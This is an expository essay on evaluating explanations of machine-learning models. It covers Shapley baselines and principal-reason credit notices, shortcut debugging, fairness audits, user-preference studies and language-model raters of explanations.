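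Credit history ranked first in that explanation (1.93), and credit inquiries in the past year ranked second (1.01). An inquiry occurs when a lender requests the applicant's credit record. The applicant can't quickly build a longer history, but having no recent inquiries would probably have been enough for approval. Nair and colleagues chose this reference only as an illustration, and their procedure works with any approved applicant.

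Choosing a reference near the threshold may not settle which reason for a decision is the main one. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 points for each recent inquiry, subtracts 0.2 for each year of credit history, and refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with two years of history and five inquiries scores 2.1.

| Reference applicant | Reference's score | Due to credit history | Due to inquiries | Leading reason |
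|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal customer: 20 years, no inquiries | −4.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | Credit history |
| Just approved: 3 years, 1 inquiry | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Inquiries |
| Just approved: 13 years, 5 inquiries | −0.1 | 2.2 | 0 | Credit history |
| Average of the two just approved: 8 years, 3 inquiries | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Credit history |

The last three references are equally close to the threshold but don't all give the same leading reason. Using an average, as the CFPB's example does, makes the choice less arbitrary, though the result depends on who applied. The CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including refused ones. Both methods are acceptable, as is any method with substantially similar results, so the law permits but doesn't require a reference near the threshold.

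Nair and colleagues also consider the approved point closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes needed for approval. They warn that the threshold is itself an estimate, and that a different reference for every customer may be hard to explain. Another option is to count only changes the applicant can make. In the example, that would mean keeping the two years of history and removing all five inquiries. Credit history would then automatically get zero, and the lender might leave out a principal reason, which the law forbids. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the calculation over many real approved applicants. The results add up exactly to the average gap in score, but the paper states that this doesn't show the lender chose suitable applicants for the comparison.

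### Factors that matter only together

The weighting in the Wells Fargo procedure is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues describe a refused applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit (high utilisation) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payment (delinquency) adds 3 on its own, and inquiries add 2.5.

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving history and utilisation 2 each. A two-reason notice therefore names delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). But resetting either history or utilisation to the reference value would remove all 4 points, more than resetting either named factor. If this applicant needed to lose 3.5 points to qualify, correcting the utilisation alone would be enough, but correcting either named factor alone would not. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit record, the applicant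 would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

Ranking the factors by what each correction would achieve on its own doesn't solve the problem. That rule would name history and utilisation, with 4 points each, but both corrections remove the same 4 points. The possible notices compare as follows:

| Factors named | Average Shapley value | Shanklin and colleagues' correlation score | Fall if the applicant corrects both |
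|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **2.75** | **0.69** | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and either history or utilisation | 2.5 | 0.60 | **7** |
| Inquiries and either history or utilisation | 2.25 | 0.51 | 6.5 |
| History and utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

Comprehensiveness, in the last column, favours naming delinquency and one of the two interacting factors, but gives no reason to prefer utilisation to history. A lender that wanted to help the applicant would probably name utilisation, which is easier to change.

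In the reverse case, suppose the model adds the same 4 points if the history is short or the utilisation is high, and the applicant has both problems. Either factor alone triggers the penalty, so this case resembles the model with two credit bureaus.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Fall if corrected alone: penalty needs both factors | Fall if corrected alone: either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
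| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Because either history or utilisation now triggers the largest penalty in the score, tests of single factors attribute none of it to either one. The Shapley values are the same as when the penalty needed both factors, although the applicant must now correct both instead of just one. The Shapley notice also names the pair whose correction helps most, delinquency and inquiries. Correcting that pair removes 5.5 points, compared with 4 for history and utilisation.

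The law doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. The CFPB's example methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which works for a traditional scorecard where every factor has its own points, but here the 4 points don't belong to any single factor. Shanklin and colleagues find that dividing a joint effect among factors avoids counting it twice, which supports Shapley values, but can hide the correction that would help the applicant most. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to explain why shares of the score should decide which reasons to disclose, but they don't offer an alternative rule.

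Congress also wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Sharing could work against this purpose too. If one of the two interacting factors were the applicant's sex, a two-reason Shapley notice would leave it out, even though changing it alone would remove 4 points. In this small example, a lender could avoid this by naming all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful, but real models usually have too many factors to name them all.

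### True to the model or true to the data

A credit notice describes one lender's model, but in other scenarios people use a model mainly to learn about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that this difference should determine whether to use independent or conditional draws, which they call interventional and observational. Independent draws give credit only to features the model uses, so the attributions are true to the model, while conditional draws share credit among correlated features, so the attributions are true to the data.

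They tested the lending case with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws.

This result follows almost directly from the set-up. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value with independent draws equals the change in the log-odds from setting that feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment measured changes in predicted risk, not how many more applicants would have been approved. The better argument for using independent draws in a credit notice is that the reasons given must be factors the model scored.

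Other scenarios need different claims, and often different baselines:

| Scenario | Claim to test | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a suspected shortcut | The output changes when this feature changes | The same input with only the suspected feature altered |
| Scientific discovery | The feature is informative about the thing under study | Conditional draws, or a reference state that matches the scientific question |
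| Auditing for direct use of a protected attribute | The output changes when only the attribute changes | Another value of the attribute, with the other features fixed |
| Auditing for stand-ins for the attribute | The output reflects the attribute through features that correlate with it | Conditional draws |

### Debugging a suspected shortcut

A developer who suspects that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them wants to know what the model responds to. Sarpong and Commey recommend independent draws for debugging because these show how the prediction would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. Conditional draws and generated infill are poorly suited to this purpose because they can restore the snow based on the rest of the photograph.

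A developer who suspects that the model relies on snow can use grass as the baseline. The developer replaces the snow with grass, leaves the dog unchanged and checks whether the probability of "husky" falls. Dogs often appear on grass, so this edit is less likely than a black patch to confuse the model for other reasons. New, unedited photographs of huskies on grass would be a further check.

Removing a feature can fail to reveal a shortcut if another feature can take its place. If the classifier also associates sledges with huskies, replacing the snow may not change its prediction for a photograph that also shows a sledge. The developer should therefore also remove the dog and the sledge and keep the snow, to test whether snow alone is enough to produce "husky". If the prediction depends on snow, adding training photographs of huskies without snow may help. If snow alone produces "husky",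 the training data may need snowy scenes without huskies.

Developers can also tolerate some false alarms because they can follow up each suspicion with another experiment, whereas a refused applicant usually has only the notice. Subhash and colleagues similarly contrast applicants with scientists. An applicant needs a short list of features without false positives, since acting on a listed feature should change the decision. A scientist may accept a longer list with some false positives, because expert knowledge can weed them out and a missed feature could hide a discovery.

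### Scientific discovery

Chen and colleagues used a cancer research problem to show when attributions should be true to the data. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that favours using few features, and checked how many of the 40 genes ranked near the top by Shapley value.

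Conditional draws found more of the right genes than independent draws, though both did better than a random order. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one, possibly the wrong one, and drop the others. Independent draws give the dropped genes no credit, while conditional draws spread credit across the whole group. A faithfulness metric that tests only the model's responses would penalize this sharing, even though it helps the biologist find genes worth testing.

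Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the baseline. An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, recovered a similar share of the genes with independent draws. It trained in seconds, while the conditional calculation needed six hours of preparation. Biologists can switch models because they don't care which one they use, but an auditor who has to explain a lender's existing model can't replace it. The outcome in the experiment was also artificial, a simple sum of genes, so the result is better evidence of why conditional draws can help than of how often they would help with real drug responses.

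The scientific question can also determine the reference state. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. From a map of one year's surface temperatures, it estimates the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, leaving out natural swings such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this single estimate with four baselines:

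| Baseline | Estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Question | Areas with the most importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map of zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Why is the world not at 0°C? | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Why is 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
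| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal when the baseline is 1850–1880 but little when it is zero. Neither importance map is wrong, because they answer different questions, but a climate scientist interested in warming has a clear reason to prefer the 1850–1880 baseline. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results whenever they used the same baseline. Comparing one method's results for zero with the other's for 1850–1880 would have made the methods appear to disagree, when the difference came from the baselines.

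These questions are about the network and only indirectly about the climate, so the map doesn't show which regions warmed most. The high latitudes warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, but the map assigns them almost no importance. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year for the network to rely on them.

Some methods implicitly fix the baseline, and with it the question the explanation answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a later review, points out that gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero. Zero may be a sensible baseline if the data record departures from normal temperatures, because it then represents the average climate, but if the data are in degrees Celsius, it represents a planet at freezing point everywhere.

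Mamalakis and colleagues think classification needs less of this care. They expect a single uninformative baseline to be enough because the classes already supply a contrast. The credit examples suggest this is too optimistic. Even when the contrast is "refused instead of approved", there are many ways to be approved, and the leading reason changed from one approved applicant to another.

### Auditing for a protected attribute

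An auditor who asks whether a model "uses" sex or age may be asking whether the model takes the attribute as an input and responds to it, or whether it reaches a similar result through correlated inputs.

Drawing replacement values independently of the other attributes suits a test of whether the model uses an attribute directly, because an unused attribute then gets an attribution of exactly zero. A suitable comparison is to change the applicant's recorded sex, keep everything else fixed and check whether the score changes. The auditor should repeat this for many applicants, because an attribute that matters only in combination with another factor will have no effect for some of them. An attribution of zero doesn't show whether the model uses proxies for sex.

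Chen and colleagues show how conditional draws can reveal that a model's features may stand in for one it doesn't use. Using health records for 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index received no importance with independent draws but some with conditional draws, because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same calculation to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

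A lender's model might use length of credit history because it predicts repayment, and older applicants tend to have longer histories. Conditional draws would then give age some importance, as they would if the lender had chosen credit history as a substitute for age, so the result can't distinguish the two cases. The result also depends on which features the auditor includes. Adding body mass index to the calculation lowered the importance of the other features, although the model had not changed. Chen and colleagues note that a simpler analysis of correlations can also identify stand-ins. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value as unsettled and compares them in an audit of equal treatment on US census data.

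The law can affect which claim an auditor needs. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the April 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which covered practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains. Auditors checking compliance with Regulation B now have more reason to concentrate on whether a model uses protected characteristics directly, while those with wider concerns about fairness would still look for stand-ins for those characteristics. A change in the rules may therefore call for a different baseline even if the model and data stay the same.

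### Where a scenario leaves several options

Experts who agree on the scenario can still disagree about the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe one such dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent draws for almost every use, because using conditional draws confuses correlation with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for managing financial risk, because independent draws test the model on combinations of values that never occur and can greatly inflate the importance of correlated features.

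Both objections apply to credit notices. A notice based on conditional draws may name a factor the model did not use, while one based on independent draws may depend on the model's outputs for impossible applicants. The legal duty rules out the first error more clearly than the second. Combining correlated inputs, as Nair and colleagues do, reduces the number of impossible applicants without attributing influence to unused inputs, but it makes the reasons less specific.

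*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes the contrast drawn by Chen and colleagues, arguing that conditional draws are true to both the data and the model. It still recommends choosing by setting, with independent draws in court and conditional draws in a hospital. It also splits each conditional attribution into a direct effect of the feature and an indirect effect through features that depend on it. An auditor could report both parts to show readers whether an attribute matters directly or only through others.

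A lender that can give only two reasons can't report everything in this way. It can justify rejecting conditional draws and an ideal customer as the reference, but it still has to choose among several applicants near the threshold. It also has to decide whether to name the factors with the largest shares of the score or those whose correction would help the applicant most.

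## What audiences prefer and how much it should count

If a lender can't decide whether a notice should name the factors with the largest shares of the score or those most worth correcting, it could ask applicants which they would rather know. The choice of metric also depends on whether applicants care more about faithfulness or about other qualities, such as brevity. The claim the lender should test is what applicants understand the notice to mean.

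### What readers take an explanation to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw on social science to argue that people explain behaviour, including that of models, by its causes and the intentions behind it. If a translation system always makes doctors male, users may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. An explanation can therefore be accurate about causes and still mislead, because readers assume an intention that isn't there.

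Their main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful, since the predictor provably received no other words. Suppose a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" is common in negative reviews, but it has also learned from human highlights not to highlight such words. It highlights "disappointed" instead, and the predictor answers "negative". The highlight is exactly the predictor's input, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have changed the answer.

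A selector could also pass on a decision through the pattern of its highlights, for example by marking the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system, the network correctly guessed 69% of decisions on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% on news articles, where chance was 25%. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, although this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

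Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a highlight might seem to make. Some of them correspond to familiar metrics, but others don't:

| What a reader may infer about the highlighted text | What would test it |
|---|---|
| It is enough for the decision | Sufficiency |
| It includes all the information behind the decision | The prediction gap on unimportant features |
| The system chose it before making the decision | Knowledge of how the system works inside |
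| The system chose it after making the decision | Knowledge of how the system works inside |

Readers who think the system highlights before deciding will treat the highlight as a summary of the text, while those who think it decides first will treat it as supporting evidence. The two-part classifier doesn't guarantee that either interpretation is right, because the selector may already have made a hidden decision. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose that the predictor first decide from the full text. The selector then picks a passage, and the system checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from that passage alone. This makes the highlight evidence for the decision, as readers would expect, though it may not be all the evidence.

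This proposal changes the system to fit what readers assume. Metrics that compare only inputs and outputs can't test claims about the order of the steps, so if readers make such assumptions, choosing a different faithfulness metric won't help. One weakness of the list of claims is that Jacovi and Goldberg drew it up without asking readers what they infer. They also expect these inferences to vary with the task, so a lender would need to ask its own applicants.

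### How people rate faithfulness against other qualities

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 end-users about which qualities of explanations matter to them. They recruited the end-users online from people with financial assets. Participants imagined using an AI system for several purposes and rated 12 criteria for its explanations from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, while all the end-users considered a personal investment tool.

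Faithfulness came first overall in both groups, with averages of 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among end-users. It didn't come first for every purpose:

| Purpose | Experts' top criterion | Experts on faithfulness | End-users' top criterion | End-users on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | Faithfulness (4.61) | 4.61 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Judging what the AI can do | Openness about the explanation's limits (4.40) | 4.09 | Comprehensibility and personalisation (both 4.28) | 4.12 |
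| Making a decision with the AI's help | Interactivity (4.29) | 4.14 | Showing the AI's uncertainty and openness about the explanation's limits (both 4.38) | 4.31 |
| Adjusting how the AI works | Showing the AI's uncertainty and interactivity (both 4.31) | 4.26 | Openness about the explanation's limits (4.44) | 4.38 |
| Learning about the subject | Openness about the explanation's limits (4.23) | 4.20 | Stability across similar cases (4.38) | 4.28 |
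| Auditing the model | Faithfulness (4.54) | 4.54 | Faithfulness (4.78) | 4.78 |

How important people considered faithfulness depended more on the purpose than on whether they were experts or end-users. The same end-users rated it 0.66 points higher for auditing the AI than for judging what the AI can do, whereas experts and end-users never differed by more than 0.24 points for the same purpose. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how the purpose changed their relative ratings of the criteria (p = 0.529).

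Personalisation was an exception, with end-users rating it 4.09 for adjusting how the AI works and experts rating it 2.94. This gap was much wider than any between the groups on faithfulness. The groups also differed significantly in their overall ratings of the criteria (p = 0.002). A developer who relied on experts' priorities might therefore judge the importance of faithfulness about right but underestimate how much users want explanations suited to their needs.

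The samples were small for detecting a difference in how two groups respond to a change of purpose, so the p-value of 0.529 is weak evidence that no difference exists. The end-users were also fairly comfortable with technology, and applicants who were refused loans might answer differently. The rankings within each purpose are uncertain too. When Liao and colleagues combined the groups, six criteria for judging what an AI can do, including faithfulness, were too close to separate statistically, so end-users may not really value comprehensibility more than faithfulness for that purpose.

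Participants also only gave opinions about imagined tasks, and Liao and colleagues warn that such opinions may not match behaviour. Rating comprehensibility slightly above faithfulness doesn't show that someone would accept a false explanation because it was easier to read.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that the kind of explanation people prefer depends on the scenario. It studied people's choices between explanations of software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. A contrastive explanation covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another, while a full explanation gives all the reasons. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In another scenario, people split into two camps, so an explanation designed for the average reader might have suited few of them.

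### Satisfied readers and successful ones

A lender could choose a notice by asking people which one they liked, if people preferred the explanations that helped them most. Two experiments tested whether they do, using "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used chess puzzles to teach people two tactics. After a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the best move. One group received no explanation. A second read uninformative explanations (for instance, that the move was the most advantageous), and a third read informative ones (for instance, that the move attacked the king and a rook at once). Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

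In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants saw the correct ages after each practice case. The uninformative explanations only restated that these ages brought the most money. The informative ones gave a reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

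| Result in the final test | No explanation | Uninformative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (high is good) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in claiming age, in years (low is good) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who read informative explanations did significantly better than those who read uninformative ones, but they were not significantly more satisfied. The chess experiment had only about 30 people per group answering the survey, so it could easily have missed a difference in satisfaction. The pension experiment tested directly for equal satisfaction and found that the two groups' satisfaction with the assistant was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.048).

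Neither experiment supported Shymanski and colleagues' expectation that people would find even an empty explanation more satisfying than none. In the pension experiment, satisfaction with the practice session was related to how well people did in the test, whichever explanations they had read. Participants answered the survey after the test, so some may have been rating their own success.

The uninformative explanations were all true, since claiming at the recommended age did bring the most money. These experiments therefore show that people can be satisfied with explanations that lack information, but they don't show whether people would also be satisfied with false ones. They also measured how well people learned a task, not whether the explanations were faithful to a model.

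In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of values changing over time, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A highlight marked the part of each graph that supposedly determined the class. Depending on the participant's group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight overlapped with the part that actually determined it. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

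People predicted less accurately when the highlights overlapped 70% or 55% with the correct ones than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not differ between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance. A small gain on a faithfulness metric may therefore not help readers, so a narrow benchmark lead is a poor reason to choose an explanation method.

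In an exploratory analysis, participants' ratings of their own experience matched their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. People given faulty explanations couldn't reliably tell whether they had understood the AI, which suggests that ratings are least useful when an evaluator most needs them.

Baer and colleagues also review three earlier studies that compared metrics with people's performance on image tasks. One found no relation between metric scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. Another found no clear link between metric scores and how well people predicted a model's answers. In the third, the method that scored best on the metrics was not the one that did best in human tests. These studies are weaker evidence about faithfulness than an experiment that varies accuracy alone, because people can often recognise a picture without an explanation,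 and the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness.

### More confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in the reference baseline, which is what replaces an absent feature. The replacements included zeros, averages, independent draws and conditional draws. The study scored each version with automatic metrics and also showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged whether cases were risky. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, some without an explanation for comparison.

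No version was best on every metric. The zero baseline did best on deletion, which this study measured by how quickly the model became uncertain as features were removed. But the metrics poorly predicted which explanations analysts found clear or felt confident using. None of the eight versions made analysts' decisions more accurate, although explanations consistently made them more confident. A company that chose its baseline by asking analysts which explanations gave them confidence could therefore make them more confident, even in their mistakes, without improving their accuracy.

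This is strong evidence against using confidence as a measure of quality, but it doesn't show that the metrics fail to predict useful explanations, because no version improved accuracy and there was therefore no improvement to predict. A faithful explanation may also do little to help someone decide whether a payment is fraudulent, because it describes the model and the model may be wrong.

The same caution applies to *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which tested automatic metrics for explanations that show what change to the input would alter the output. The metrics agreed only weakly with people's ratings, and combining several didn't reliably help. The paper concludes that the metrics can't replace human judgements of quality. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will like, but if people also like explanations that are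 empty or wrong, a good faithfulness metric should score those explanations lower than people do.

Performance is a better guide when the task depends on the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes such a test for explanations that language models write. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, with and without the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate.

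An evaluator still has to choose the related questions. In the model with two credit bureaus, an observer who reads "bureau A reported a bankruptcy" may wrongly expect the score to fall if only that report is removed, but will rightly expect it to fall if both bureaus' reports are removed. The explanation would fail a test that asked only about the first case and pass one that asked only about the second.

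### Language models as stand-ins for an audience

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models to rate explanations in people's place. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods. A prompt told the model to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and the model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including simplicity, clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The main analysis covers 9,988 sets of ratings of text explanations.

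The role in the prompt accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity, but only 7% for faithfulness. This difference may reflect how well GPT-5.4 follows a description of end-users rather than what real end-users think. The end-user prompt described someone with no technical background who just wanted a clear, simple explanation, so it is unsurprising that the model gave technical explanations low ratings for simplicity. The result may therefore not be good evidence that audiences disagree more about presentation than about accuracy.

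The faithfulness ratings have a more serious problem, which is that GPT-5.4 had no direct way to find out whether an explanation was accurate. It saw the model's type and prediction, some of the input values, the name of the explanation method and the explanation, but it couldn't change the input and rerun the model. The explanation method accounted for 87% of the variation in these ratings, and SHAP scored 2.23 points higher than LIME on average. GPT-5.4 may have been rating the methods by their reputations.

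Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings for SHAP and LIME with a standard removal metric and found a correlation of −0.13, so explanations that did better on the metric were, if anything, rated slightly less faithful. The ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly. As Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge, SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which may explain much of that correlation.

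As a check on GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people were asked to judge explanations of a prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The comparison used average ratings of four text explanations on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs, and the correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.69. If both gave high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation could be high even if people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which explanation was best.

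Choosing between explanations requires agreement within each quality. These correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, with 0.80 for faithfulness, but each is based on only four explanations. Two random orderings of four items have a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six.

The human check also can't validate the four roles, because Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged GPT-5.4's ratings across the roles before comparing them with people's ratings. So they did not test whether real managers rate explanations as GPT-5.4 does when it plays a manager. Two other language models rated the same explanations, and their faithfulness ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.71 and 0.57. The models may agree because all three recognised faithful explanations, or because all three had learned the same opinions about SHAP and LIME.

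Adding random and uninformative explanations to the comparison would help separate these possibilities. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which studies explanations written by language models, includes an uninformative control. It also tests what a judge can do with an explanation, such as predicting how the model will respond to a changed input, instead of relying on ratings. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model playing the reader in such tests can bypass the explanation. If it can work out the likely answer from the input, it will predict well however bad the explanation is.

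Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their system as a way to screen explanations before studies with people, not as a replacement for them. It could help find notices that are confusing or badly organised. A more capable language model might judge faithfulness properly if it could run the model being explained. But it would then have to decide which inputs to alter and what to replace the removed features with, so it would already be choosing the metric and baseline that its ratings were supposed to help choose.

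### What a preference can and cannot change

Preferences are a good reason to change an explanation's format, because an explanation is no use to someone who can't read it. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users and found only one that included people who reported a visual impairment. They then showed SHAP and LIME explanations of traffic predictions to three people with sight loss. All three said that the simplified versions gave a better overall understanding than the detailed ones, and participants preferred short text to complex charts. Three people are too few to support a general rule.

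Changing an explanation's format can also change the claim that needs testing. In this study, the simplified SHAP chart showed each feature's average importance, while the detailed one also showed whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted traffic. A traffic manager who switched to the simplified chart would no longer see the direction of each effect, so the designers would need to test a different claim or state the direction in words.

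Using preferences as weights is riskier. Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation method on each criterion, multiplying each score by people's importance rating for the intended purpose, and adding the results. Experts rated faithfulness highest for auditing, but if each score runs from 0 to 1, it still contributes at most 4.54 of the 42.55 available points. A completely unfaithful explanation with perfect scores on the other 11 criteria would therefore get 89% of the maximum. The weights make sense only for choosing among explanations that are already faithful enough for the purpose.

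Making explanations more appealing doesn't reliably make them more accurate. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that two ways of training image models improved the plausibility of their explanations more consistently than their faithfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that fitting explanations to the intentions people read into a model can also make them more plausible without making them more faithful. This is most dangerous when the model is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was incorrect. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explainer who aims to persuade has a different goal from a reader who wants to understand the decision, and they consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem.

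Preferences should count more when people are choosing what an explanation should tell them than when they are choosing between finished explanations. If applicants say they would rather know what to correct than how the lender divided up the score, that is a good reason to test notices by the effect of corrections, as long as the notices still meet the legal requirements. The applicants have then helped to choose what the notices claim, but whether a particular notice's claim is true depends on how the model behaves. If they pick their favourite from several finished notices, they may choose the shortest or the most reassuring one without knowing whether it is true.

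Suppose most applicants to the lender that uses two credit bureaus prefer a notice that names only bureau A's bankruptcy report, because it is short and seems to give them one thing to fix. Correcting that report alone would not lower their score, no matter how many of them prefer the notice. The lender could keep the notice short and make it true by saying that a bankruptcy report from either bureau is enough to add the ten points.

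## A procedure for choosing the metric and the baseline

Anyone can check a credit notice against a two-term formula, but checking a claim about a trained network requires a metric and a baseline. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing them, and the most explicit ones concern the baseline.

### Keeping the baseline that does least damage

When Saifullah and colleagues built *DocXEval*, they chose its baselines with a test that involves no explanations. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the words and image patches in each document and measured how much worse the model did its task. Their models take several types of input, such as text, word positions and images, so they listed candidate replacements for each type and tried every combination with three random seeds. The average performance with a candidate $b$ is

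$$\bar f(b, \alpha) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_b|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_b}\;\frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=1}^{3} f(c, \alpha, r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share replaced, $\mathcal{C}_b$ the set of combinations that include $b$, and $f(c, \alpha, r)$ the model's accuracy or similar score with combination $c$ and seed $r$. Subtracting the model's performance on intact documents gives its sensitivity to $b$. For each type of input, Saifullah and colleagues kept the candidate with the smallest average fall over the four shares.

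In an example with LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image together, replacing the image with an average image did less damage than replacing it with a random one. For positions, a row of zeros did less damage than the model's padding symbol. For text, the best replacement was the symbol that stands for a hidden word. The differences between replacements grew as more of the document was replaced.

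The replacement that does the least damage may just remove the least information. Saifullah and colleagues reason that every candidate removes information, so extra damage probably comes from out-of-distribution inputs, but candidates can remove different amounts. A replacement that copied each word onto itself would do no damage and would be selected. None of their candidates is that extreme, but a milder version of the problem is likely. Suppose replacement P lowers accuracy by 12 points, 10 because it removes all the information in a patch and 2 because the resulting inputs are out of distribution. Replacement Q lowers accuracy by 9 points, 4 because it removes only some of the information and 5 because its inputs are further out of distribution. The rule selects Q, although Q removes less information and its inputs are further out of distribution.

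The hidden-word symbol may have benefited in this way. Models of this kind learn by guessing hidden words from their surroundings, so the symbol is familiar to them, but it may also prompt them to restore the missing word. Either effect could explain a small fall in performance. The rule is safer for comparing replacements known to remove the same information, such as two fixed images that carry nothing from the original page.

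Choosing the baseline for each type of input separately can also miss the best combination. Suppose the model has these accuracies:

| | Image replacement 1 | Image replacement 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replacement 1 | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Text replacement 2 | 88% | 60% | 74% |
| Average | 79% | 75% | |

Text replacement 1 and image replacement 1 have the best averages, but together they give 70%, while text replacement 1 with image replacement 2 gives 90%. Saifullah and colleagues tested every combination, so they could have compared them directly.

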